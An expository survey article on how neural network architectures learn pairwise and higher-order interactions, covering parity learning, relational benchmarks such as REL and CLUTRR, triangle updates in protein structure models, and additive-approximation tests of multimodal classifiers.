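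The second task used the same kind of treasures but asked for the colours of the two furthest apart. Each location had eight coordinates from 0 to 20, and the distance was the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. With 60,000 training examples, sum pooling reached 21 per cent accuracy and graph networks more than 90 per cent. Always giving the most common answer would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so the sum-pooling network had learned something, but not the rule. Its failure was not due to a lack of size, since Xu and colleagues tried layers of up to 5,000 neurons for sum pooling and at most 256 for the graph networks.

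The third task was a shortest-path problem in which a player had to reach a particular monster, defeating other monsters of increasing strength on the way. Each step's weight was the distance travelled times the difference in strength, and the networks had to learn this rule as well. The best routes had up to seven stops, so Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds, but graph networks got 94 per cent right with four rounds and 95 per cent with seven. Xu and colleagues explain this with a search from both ends. After k rounds, a network can have computed the lowest total weights from the start and to the goal for routes with up to k stops, and joining the two covers routes with up to 2k stops.

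Doubling the training data for this task from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round graph network's accuracy by 23 points and the sum-pooling network's by only 0.2. Sum pooling might still learn the task from far more data.

Graph networks failed on the fourth task, subset sum, which was to decide whether some of six whole numbers between −200 and 200 add up to zero. A network that applied one shared module to every possible subset and took the largest result reached 98 per cent accuracy, while all the others did much worse. The answer can depend on six numbers together, which a step on pairs cannot check directly. This is a more likely reason for the failure than the one Xu and colleagues give, which is that the problem is NP-hard. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves the problem quickly for all large inputs, but six numbers have only 63 non-empty subsets, and a well-known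 algorithm solves the problem for small whole numbers by updating a list of reachable sums one number at a time.

### Why the range is easy and the furthest pair is hard

Xu and colleagues support their prediction about the furthest pair with a short proof. Let g(x, y) be a function that is zero exactly when x = y, such as a distance. Then no function f satisfies g(x, y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. If one did, setting y = x would give 2f(x) = g(x, x) = 0 for every x. So f would be zero everywhere, and g(x, y) would be zero even for different elements, which contradicts the definition of g.

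The proof is correct, but it only rules out a sum without a decoder. With a decoder, the sum and the sum of squares of two numbers are enough to compute |x − y|. The claim therefore does not show that sum-pooling networks cannot represent distances. They have low accuracy on the furthest pair because they fail to learn a rule that generalises.

Both treasure tasks ask for the largest difference over all pairs. For single numbers, that is the largest number minus the smallest, so a sum-pooling network can find the two extremes separately and subtract. With two coordinates, the distance between two points is |a| + |b|, where a and b are the differences in each coordinate. This equals the largest of a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b, so the largest distance in a set of points is the larger of the ranges of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. For the points (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4), the sums are 0, 5 and 5,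 with a range of 5, and the differences are 0, 3 and −3, with a range of 6. The largest distance is 6, between (4, 1) and (1, 4).

Eight coordinates have 256 sign combinations, which give 128 ranges because opposite combinations share a range. To name the colours as well, a network can store the maximum for each sign combination and each of the six colours, or 1,536 pooled numbers. The decoder then looks for the largest sum of two maxima with opposite sign combinations. Max pooling works better for this solution because sum pooling can only approximate the maxima, and separating two nearly equal distances would require exponentials too large for 32-bit numbers.

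So a pooled solution of moderate size exists, but training would have to find all 256 sign combinations and a decoder that compares the results, while a graph network only has to learn one distance function. This fits the idea behind algorithmic alignment, but it is an argument about which solution is simpler, not a proof that sum pooling needs more data.

### Picking out a few elements

*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* proves that architectures differ in how many examples they need to learn a variant of sparse averaging, in which each output depends only on the q elements whose positions are given in a list. An attention layer with at least q heads can learn the task from a number of examples that hardly grows with the total number of elements, N. Fully connected networks of any size need a number that grows at least in proportion to N, and recurrent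 networks need at least some power of N. These two lower bounds hold even with unlimited computing time.

If all elements share the same list of positions, recurrent networks also need almost no extra data for longer inputs, while fully connected networks still need more. Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every position, so part of the advantage over fully connected networks comes from sharing weights rather than from attention. The comparison does not include sum pooling, which also shares weights.

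Such results describe the best network that fits the data, which gradient descent may not find. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, proved that gradient descent successfully trains a one-layer transformer on a similar selection task. The trained network also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data.

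### Learning XOR and parity

Pure interactions are harder for gradient descent to learn. In the parity problem, the input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, but the learner does not know which k. For k = 2 this is XOR. No single bit is correlated with the label, nor is the product of any wrong group of bits. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a learner that has found all but one of the relevant bits gets no sign that it is close.

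Parity is hard for gradient descent even though a small number of examples is enough to identify the right group of bits. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible groups, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 25 examples, almost certainly only the right group is left, and a computer can find it by checking every group. Gradient descent works with averages over examples, and methods that rely on slightly noisy averages need on the order of n^k such averages.

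Barak and colleagues trained fully connected networks, transformers and single neurons with unusual activations to compute the parity of k bits out of n, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. All of them could learn the task, and the number of training steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The error usually stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

They found that the networks were not searching at random during the flat period. A random search would sometimes succeed early by chance, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar times to succeed, even with different examples.

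The gradient contains a weak signal about which bits are relevant, even while the network's answers are no better than guesses. For a label y, gradient descent at first changes a neuron's weight on bit i in proportion to the average of y × x_i over all examples, counting those that don't activate the neuron as 0. If y = x₁x₂, then y × x₁ is x₂, because x₁² = 1, while for an irrelevant bit such as x₃ the product is x₁x₂x₃. Suppose there are five bits and a ReLU neuron gives each a weight of 1, so it is active when at least three bits are +1. The average is then 0.1875 for each relevant bit and −0.0625 for each irrelevant one, so the relevant weights change three times as fast.

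For a parity of k bits, the comparison is between the average products of k − 1 bits and of k + 1 bits. These averages generally shrink as k grows, so the signal becomes harder to distinguish from noise when the number of examples is limited.

Pairwise interactions are the easiest case. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn the XOR of two unknown bits in a d-bit input from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. At first the neurons change almost independently, and a small fraction of them come to respond mainly to the two bits. These neurons then grow until they dominate the output.

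### XOR with two attention heads

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, studied the same task with a one-layer transformer. It has two heads, each with one learned query that assigns weights to positions without looking at the bits there. The output is

−(weighted sum of the bits from head 1) × (weighted sum of the bits from head 2)

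If each head puts all its weight on one of the two relevant positions, the output is exactly the label. The interaction comes from multiplying two pooled sums, a step Han and Ghoshdastidar built into the network. The heads themselves do not compare bits.

A single large gradient step, calculated over all possible inputs, provably makes the heads settle on different relevant positions. The two queries start in opposite directions, which keeps them from choosing the same position. The number of learned weights grows only as a power of log d, whereas fully connected networks need at least on the order of d weights because their first layer connects to every bit.

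The advantage in weights does not carry over to the proven data requirement. For a limited training set, their theorem requires on the order of d⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about d for Glasgow's network. They consider their bound loose, and far fewer examples were enough in their experiments. With 30 bits, softmax attention learned the task in almost every run, while linear attention did so in only about half, and much more slowly.

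### When more data slows training

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers and fully connected networks on parities of half of the input bits. These are high-order interactions, since the parity for an 18-bit input depends on nine bits at once. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, both learned parity for inputs of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network learned it for 22 bits, while the transformer got worse.

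The table gives the transformer's percentage accuracy on 18-bit inputs. In the right-hand columns, the number of training steps grew with the number of examples, so the network saw each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | Training, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Training, steps scaled | Test, steps scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
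| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When trained for a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorised small training sets but could not fit large ones within those steps. More data helped only with more training, and even then, larger sets could take longer to learn. The two settings are identical for 8,000 examples, so the five-point gap between their test accuracies indicates how much the results vary between runs.

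The transformer performed better with wrong labels, and the fully connected network performed better on parities of many bits. Paren warns against ranking the two on these results, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and the two used different training settings. Still, the fully connected networks needed fewer weights and less computation to learn parities, which one would not expect from the theory of Han and Ghoshdastidar. But that theory concerns two relevant bits and very long inputs.

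### Low-order interactions first

Unlike parity, most real data contain interactions of many orders, and networks tend to learn the lower ones first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, measured this in networks that learn to predict a hidden word from the words around it. They considered interactions between words in the log-probability of a text, where the order is the number of words involved, including the hidden one.

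To tell the orders apart, Rende and colleagues needed texts with interactions only up to a known order. They produced these with a simplified attention network whose weights depend on the positions of the words but not on the words themselves, with squaring between the layers. Squaring a sum of contributions from single words creates products of two words, so two layers can relate the hidden word to two others at once, which is an interaction of order three. With n layers, the order reaches 2^(n−1) + 1, which is 9 for four layers and 33 for six. They trained these networks on a collection of simple children's stories and used them to rewrite stories word by word. They then trained an ordinary transformer on the original stories and tested it on the rewritten ones as training progressed.

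| Highest order in the test text | When the transformer's error stopped improving much |
|---|---|
| 3 | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A network that predicts the next word learned interactions in the same order. In a simpler test, Rende and colleagues generated data from four-way interactions alone. The error of a three-layer network levelled off near the lowest error possible for a model with pairwise interactions, then near the lowest possible for one with three-way interactions, before the network learned the rest.

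They traced this to the gradient. In a two-layer version of the simplified network, the second layer receives the words both directly and through the first layer, so it can learn pairwise interactions on its own. The gradient for the first layer's weights is multiplied by those same weights and by the second layer's weights. If all these weights start at zero, the first layer does not change, and if they start close to zero, it changes slowly until the second layer has learned something.

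Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten stories may contain correlations left over from the rewriting. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the more general objection that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be those that low-order statistics explain. This objection does not apply to the parity experiments, where parities of more bits took longer to learn even though every combination of bits was equally common.

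A network may also learn only a simple rule if that rule works well on its training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether transformers learn to decide if a path connects two nodes of a graph. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for graphs in which connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart, which is 9 for two layers. The network learned the correct algorithm if most training graphs were within this limit. Graphs beyond the limit led it towards a rule of thumb based on how many neighbours each node has, which is a property of single nodes. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm when they were trained only on graphs within the limit.

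### Same or different

Deciding whether two objects in an image are the same is one of the simplest pairwise tasks, but neural networks have often failed at it. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which uses attention between image patches, to classify two objects as the same or different. The test objects had not appeared in training. On squiggles (random closed curves), both networks did no better than chance when they started from random weights. The transformer failed to learn the task from 6,400 images even though its attention operates on pairs of patches.

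Both networks succeeded after being pre-trained to match images with their captions. On new objects of the same kind, the transformer got almost every image right and the convolutional network did nearly as well. The table gives the pre-trained transformer's accuracy in per cent, by the objects used in its same-different training and in the test.

| Trained on | Tested on squiggles | Tested on handwritten characters | Tested on coloured shapes | Tested on photographs of objects |
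|---|---|---|---|---|
| squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| photographs of objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Squiggles have no colour or texture, so a network trained on them has to compare shapes, which also works for the other objects. A network trained on coloured shapes or photographs can instead rely on colour and texture, which does not help with squiggles. A high test score on one kind of object is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what "same" means.

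The training method can also determine whether a network learns the task. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convolutional networks on ten kinds of shapes. With standard training, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent on most kinds, even though the test images showed the same kinds of shapes as the training images. The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that work well after a small adjustment to each new task. With this method, a network with six convolutional layers got almost everything right, and it reached about 95 per cent on most kinds of shapes left out of training. Part of the gain may come from letting the network adjust to four to ten labelled images before it answers.

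Large models that combine images and text now handle some relational tasks well. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed such models two images with the same pattern, for example a small object, a large one and another small one, and gave the pattern a made-up name. The models then chose which of two further images deserved the name. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other had the old objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the same pattern. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent when asked to think step by step. Larger models within a family usually chose it more often, though the test measures a preference, since neither answer is strictly wrong.

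Even when a model's internal vectors contain the information needed for a comparison, its answer may not use it. In a test from *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B found the exact copy of a squiggle among several images 41 per cent of the time. A direct comparison of the model's image vectors found the copy every time. This comparison is easy because the copies are identical down to the pixel, but the result rules out the explanation that the vectors lacked the detail needed to tell the squiggles apart.

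## Relations among three or more elements

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the interaction between the first two bits for each value of the third.

| Third bit | Parity when the first two bits are 00, 10, 01, 11 | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |

If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two mixed differences average to zero, and the functional ANOVA assigns all of the variance to the three-way term. A pair network whose decoder only takes a weighted sum can do no better than always output 0.5. A decoder with a hidden layer does not have this limit, because it can compute the parity from the number of ones.

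### Counting triangles

A triangle in a graph is a group of three nodes that all share edges with each other. If a_uv is 1 when an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise, then

number of triangles = sum of a_uv × a_vw × a_uw over all groups of three nodes

A term is zero if any of its edges is missing. Relative to a graph with no edges, the count therefore consists entirely of three-way interactions between edges.

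A model can still predict the count well without these interactions, because graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles. In random graphs of 20 nodes where each edge is present with probability one half, the number of edges alone explains about 93 per cent of the variance in the number of triangles, and the three-way terms explain less than 2 per cent. A better test uses graphs that differ only in how their edges are arranged. For example, a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles both have six edges and two neighbours for every node, but the ring contains no triangles.

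One can count triangles by combining two numbers at a time. Summing a_uw × a_vw over all w gives the number of neighbours that nodes u and v have in common. Multiplying this by a_uv and summing over all ordered pairs counts each triangle six times, so the total must be divided by 6. In the ring, adjacent nodes have no common neighbours, so the result is 0. In the two triangles, each of the 12 ordered adjacent pairs has one common neighbour, so the result is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. The calculation has to store a number for every pair of nodes, whereas message passing stores vectors only for single nodes.

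A stack of pair operations can produce three-way interactions, as in the triangle count and parity. For parity, one step computes the XOR of two bits and the next computes the XOR of that result and the third bit. A single operation can instead take three elements at once, as k-ary pooling does for k = 3. Later layers then have less to compute, but the operation itself takes far more computation.

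### HyperAttention

Ustaomeroglu and Qu extended attention to groups of three. In the linear version of their HyperAttention, every element i gives a score to each pair of elements j and k, and the output is

new vector of i = sum over pairs j, k of score(x_i, x_j, x_k) × value(x_j, x_k)

The score is a weighted sum of all products that take one entry from each of the three vectors. With d entries per vector, there are d³ weights, compared with d² for the score table of ordinary linear attention.

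Their example is an agent that earns a reward for each pair of its allies who are not allied with each other. Suppose traders ally with farmers and with miners, but farmers and miners do not ally. A trader's reward is then the number of farmers times the number of miners, which is 6 for two farmers and three miners. One layer of linear attention gives the trader a fixed amount per farmer plus a fixed amount per miner, so it cannot compute this product. HyperAttention can, by giving a score of 1 to each group of one trader, one farmer and one miner, and 0 to all other groups.

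Scoring every group of three takes time proportional to the cube of the set size, but the reward can also be computed by multiplying two pooled sums, the number of farmers and the number of miners. Ustaomeroglu and Qu similarly use techniques from linear attention to reduce the computation. As with pairs, whether the network needs to process triples depends on whether the function can be computed from a few sums over single elements.

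They also proposed the similarly named HyperFeatureAttention, which instead multiplies several scores for the same two elements. It suits elements with several features. For example, if agents have one of 10 labels and one of 100 positions, ordinary linear attention needs an entry for each of the 1,000 combinations, so its score table has a million weights. If the effect of one agent on another is a function of their labels times a function of their positions, HyperFeatureAttention needs only two tables, with 100 and 10,000 weights.

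### Comparing groups with templates

Some relations concern the pattern within a group. The pattern of the triplet (cat, dog, cat) is ABA, and a person can match it to (red, blue, red) although the two triplets have no element in common. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, designed a network for such tasks. One layer works as follows:

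1. For every pair of elements, the network computes several relations. Each is a dot product of two encoded vectors, so it measures how similar the elements are in some respect.
2. The network selects groups of elements with attention, using learned queries. A penalty during training pushes the attention weights towards 0 or 1, so that each query picks out one element.
3. Learned templates, called graphlet filters, hold a weight for every pair of positions in a group. Multiplying these by the group's relations and adding up gives a score for how well the group fits the template.
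4. The scores from all the templates form a vector for each group. These vectors are the elements of the next layer, which can compare whole groups with each other.

For the ABA pattern, the relation can be 1 if two elements are the same and 0 if not. A template with weight 1 for the pair of first and third positions and −1 for the other two pairs gives ABA a score of 1, ABC a score of 0, and AAA, AAB and ABB a score of −1.

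Such a score is a weighted sum of pair relations, so it contains no three-way interaction unless a later step adds one. The card game Set, one of Altabaa and Lafferty's test tasks, needs such a step. Three cards form a set if, in each attribute such as colour, they are all the same or all different. If the three colours are random, knowing two of them doesn't help predict whether the rule holds for colour, because whatever those two are, exactly one of the three possible colours of the last card satisfies it. The number of matching pairs does determine whether the rule holds, since it is 3 if all colours are the same, 0 if all differ and 1 otherwise. A template can count the matches, but a nonlinear step must then give the same result for 0 and 3.

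Altabaa and Lafferty report that their network outperformed transformers, graph networks and earlier relational networks on Set and on a collection of tasks about rules between geometric shapes. The network differs from a transformer in both its explicit pair relations and how it forms groups, so this result alone does not show that the groups caused the improvement.

### Triangle updates in protein models

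A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Models that predict the shape, such as AlphaFold, keep a vector z_ij for every pair of residues i and j, which holds information such as how far apart they might be. The distances are not independent. If i is 5 ångströms from k and j is 4 ångströms from k, then i and j are at most 9 apart. The models therefore revise every pair vector through all possible third residues. In triangle multiplication, the update is

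change in z_ij = sum over k of A(z_ik) × B(z_jk)

where A and B apply learned weights and the multiplication is entry by entry. If each z is a single number, 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge, and A and B leave it unchanged, the sum is the number of common neighbours of i and j. The formula has the same form as the pairwise step in counting triangles.

Triangle attention uses the same three pairs but gives each k a weight that depends on all three. Both operations take time proportional to the cube of the number of residues. For 2,048 residues, there are roughly four million pairs, and each needs a sum over 2,048 terms, which makes about 8.6 billion terms in total.

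Several groups have tried to reduce the computation this takes. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* introduces Pairmixer, which keeps triangle multiplication but drops triangle attention and the updates to single residues. It was about as accurate as the full design, took 34 per cent less computing time to train and ran four times as fast on 2,048 tokens (residues or small-molecule atoms).

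The same researchers trained a transformer without pair updates in the main part of the network. Pairmixer scored higher than this transformer on lDDT, a measure of local distance accuracy, for 93.7 per cent of test structures. Of 70 antibody-target complexes, Pairmixer predicted 23 per cent acceptably and the transformer 8 per cent. On 27 RNA structures, the transformer did slightly better, with an average lDDT of 0.61 against 0.59. Since the transformer lacked the whole pair update, the comparison does not separate the benefit of revising pair vectors from the benefit of using third residues to do so.

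Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, tested TriHyena, a substitute for triangle attention that needs less computation. To update z_ij, it combines z_ik with z_ki for every k and weights the result by a learned function of the distance between j and k along the chain. It does not use z_jk, so the side of the triangle between j and k contributes only through this distance. A fast Fourier transform can therefore compute all the sums together, and the amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of pairs. For 2,048 residues, training was up to seven times as fast as with an optimised version of triangle attention.

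Three reduced versions of the structure model RosettaFold-3 were trained from scratch. The table gives the average lDDT, where higher is better. Interfaces are the places where two molecules touch.

| Pair updates | Protein | Protein–protein interfaces | Interfaces with small molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle multiplication and triangle attention | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
| triangle multiplication and TriHyena | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
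| TriHyena only | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

Replacing triangle attention did not lower accuracy, but replacing both operations lowered it at interfaces by about 0.04. One would expect this drop if the relation between j and k matters most when they belong to different molecules, where distance along the chain means little. Moradzadeh and colleagues suggest two other possible causes. The networks trained on pieces of 256 tokens but had to predict structures of up to 1,100, and TriHyena depends on the arbitrary order in which the chains are listed. In Genie2, a model that generates new protein shapes, replacing all the triangle multiplications with TriHyena made no measurable difference.

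### Composing relations along a chain

A triangle update can derive a relation between i and j from their relations with k. Family relations combine in the same way. If Ida is Bea's sister and Bea is Carl's mother, Ida is Carl's aunt. If Carl is also Dan's father, Ida is Dan's great-aunt. A longer chain needs more steps, each of which replaces two neighbouring relations with one.

CLUTRR, a benchmark on family relations, trains models on problems with up to four such steps and tests them on up to ten. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, note that the most successful neural networks on CLUTRR exploit the fact that one path between the two people always contains the answer. Their own benchmark, NoRA, includes problems for which no path is enough. One of their examples has these facts:

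- John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve.
- Mary is a colleague of Bob, who lives in either Paris or Rome.

The model has to learn from other examples that schoolmates are underage, that underage children live with their parents and that colleagues live in the same place. It can then conclude that John is underage, that Mary lives in Rome and that Bob does too, which rules out Paris. A path connects Mary to Rome through John, but the conclusion also depends on Eve, who is not on that path. Das and colleagues found that leading neural networks for this kind of reasoning performed poorly on NoRA.

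Each rule in the example involves at most three people or places, and a solver can apply the rules one at a time. A problem can therefore require many steps, and information from outside the path, without requiring the solver to consider more than three entities at once.

### Relational complexity and the REL benchmark

Relational complexity, a concept from cognitive science, measures how many independent things a solver has to consider at once in a single reasoning step. *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, by Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues, introduces a benchmark that varies this number in mathematics, biology and chemistry. The paper tests Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, all language models from late 2025.

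Each mathematical task is a grid of numbers with one missing entry. The model must work out the unstated rule and choose among eight answers, so random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all grid sizes, where n is the number of entries in a row.

| Rule | Rated complexity | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
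| all entries in a row are equal | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| entries rise or fall by a fixed amount | 2 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| every row has the same numbers in a different order | n | 80 | 59 | 54 |
| last entry is the sum of the others, some with a minus sign | n | 28 | 24 | 17 |
| each entry is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| each entry is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 59 | 51 | 54 |
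| each entry is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Accuracy on the rules rated n fell as the grids grew. Claude and Gemini dropped to chance on 30 × 30 grids with reordered rows. On 9 × 9 grids with row sums, only GPT 5.2 did better than chance, with 21 per cent accuracy.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), the benchmark paper, concludes that accuracy depends more on relational complexity than on input size. Marinka Zitnik, the senior researcher, says in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026) that AI systems struggle when tasks "require reasoning about many interacting pieces simultaneously".

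### Can the hard tasks be done in steps?

Relational complexity differs from the order of an interaction. For example, a row sum is additive once the signs are known, so it has no interactions, but its relational complexity is n.

The ratings also depend on how one imagines the task being solved. One chemistry question is whether up to 50 molecules have the same formula. It is rated 2 however many molecules there are, because a solver can remember the formula and check one molecule at a time. The same reasoning applies to the row sum. In one example, the rows are (723, 38, 761), (152, 204, 356) and (233, 279, ?). The first row shows that both signs are plus, so the answer is 233 + 279 = 512. With more entries, the solver can keep a running total and add one number at a time.

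Finding the signs is the difficult part. A 9 × 9 grid has 256 possible combinations, and testing them all on one row takes about 500 additions if the solver reuses partial sums. A 15 × 15 grid has 16,384 combinations and needs about 33,000 additions. Treating the complete rows as linear equations takes roughly a thousand multiplications, but the numbers are long. The work grows quickly with grid size although each step involves only a few numbers, so the low scores may reflect the length of the search.

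The grids with reordered rows are even easier to solve in steps, since the missing number is the one that appears in the other rows but not in this one. Claude almost always found the answer once it settled on the right rule. When it failed, it often switched between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. For the sum modulo 7, the models have to guess an unusual rule, which could explain why all three stayed at chance. The rating also doesn't predict difficulty across rules. With five-digit entries, GPT 5.2 solved 91 per cent of 9 × 9 grids with reordered rows, rated 9, but only 25 per cent of 3 × 3 grids with row sums, rated 3.

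The researchers tested whether more reasoning would help by raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. On 9 × 9 row sums, GPT 5.2 improved from 15.2 to 17.6 per cent and Claude from 15.2 to 16.8 per cent, gains of three and two answers out of 125 grids. Even the higher limit leaves little room for a long search, so the test does not show what the models could do with many more tokens.

### Naming every member of a group

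In the biology task, the model receives DNA sequences and a family tree of taxa, which are groups of organisms such as species. It has to name all the distantly related taxa that share a stretch of DNA that arose independently in each. An answer counts only if the whole list is right. The table compares the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, with the accuracy expected if a model identified each taxon correctly with a probability of 0.77, independently of the others.

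| Number of taxa to name | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 15 | 30 | 35 | 34 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected with a fixed chance per taxon | 59 | 46 | 35 | 27 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Accuracy fell from 35 per cent with 4 taxa to 1 per cent with 25, but a fixed chance of error on each taxon would produce an even steeper fall. The scoring alone could therefore explain the decline, without any limit on how many taxa a model can consider together. Accuracy was lower with two taxa than with four, probably because the researchers varied the other settings, such as the length of the shared stretch, mainly in questions with two taxa, which made some of them very hard.

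They also gave a model step-by-step instructions for the task. Accuracy rose from 45 to 65 per cent with 4 taxa but stayed at 5 per cent with 25. They attribute this to the difficulty of tracking many taxa at once, though a model that works in steps can still make a mistake at any step.

### Recognising a three-way interaction

Another task in the benchmark tests understanding of interactions directly. The model receives the measured fitness of a protein with every combination of a few mutations and chooses the best description of how the mutations interact. In one example, fitness is 2.40 for the original protein, 1.75 and 1.25 for the single mutations, and 0.57 for the two together. The mixed difference is 0.57 − 1.75 − 1.25 + 2.40 = −0.03, so the mutations act almost independently.

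GPT 5.2 correctly answered 76 to 83 per cent of questions about interactions between two mutations, depending on the protein. With three mutations, where the answer can depend on the three-way interaction, it scored between 16 and 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Calculating the three-way term only requires adding and subtracting eight numbers. But an interaction counts only if it exceeds 12 per cent of the range of fitness values, and the published example question does not mention this threshold.

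### Results for a later model

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 on a chemistry task in which a model receives some of the molecules with a given formula and has to list the missing ones, 29 on average. GPT-5.4 found only 9 per cent of them, even with access to the chemistry program RDKit. Without the program, GPT 5.2 found 13 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 found 30 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro found 35 per cent. The molecules GPT-5.4 listed were right more often than those of GPT 5.2, so it may have stopped too early. RDKit can check whether a molecule is valid, but the researchers used a different program, Surge, to generate the complete lists of molecules for the questions, and they did not report testing a model with access to it.

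## Testing whether a trained model uses interactions

A network with a pair operation can still compute a sum of contributions from single elements, because its encoder can ignore one of its two inputs. Training may produce weights that do this if they predict the data well enough. To find out what a trained model does, researchers change its inputs and observe how its outputs change, which works for any architecture.

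### Fitting the best additive approximation

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a test for classifiers that receive a text and an image:

1. Run the trained model on every combination of a text and an image from the test set, including texts and images that do not belong together.
2. For each text, average the outputs over all images. For each image, average them over all texts.
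3. Replace the output for a text and its own image by (average for the text) + (average for the image) − (overall average).
4. Compare the accuracy of these new outputs with that of the original ones.

Step 3 gives the additive function of text and image closest to the model in squared error, which is the functional ANOVA without the pairwise term. Any accuracy lost in step 4 therefore came from interactions between text and image. The additive function can still include interactions among the words of a text, because the test treats the whole text as one element. For 500 test examples, step 1 takes 250,000 runs of the model.

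The table gives scores out of 100. The first two tasks ask questions about images, and their designers balanced the data so that the question alone is not enough to determine the answer. The other three had not been balanced this way.

| Task | Always the same answer | Trained model | Its additive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQA 2.0) | 23.4 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 18.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
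| How text and image relate in a tweet | 17.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Which Reddit post is more popular | 50.0 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Removing the model's interactions lowered its score by 19 to 30 points on the balanced tasks, but by essentially nothing on six of seven unbalanced tasks. On the sentiment task, a linear model scored 76.1 and a more flexible one scored 80.9. The flexible model's additive approximation, which leaves out interactions between text and image, scored 80.7, so nearly all of the gain came from handling the text and the image better separately. Without that third score, one could easily misread the gain as evidence of interactions.

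Accuracy can also hide an interaction. The table applies step 3 to AND and XOR, with all four input pairs equally common.

| Inputs | AND | Additive approximation | XOR | Additive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

Thresholding the additive approximation of AND at 0.5 classifies every input correctly, even though the interaction it misses accounts for a third of the variance. The share of variance missed is therefore a more sensitive measure of interactions than lost accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) shows that, for independent inputs, this share is exactly what a reader loses when one plot per input replaces the model.

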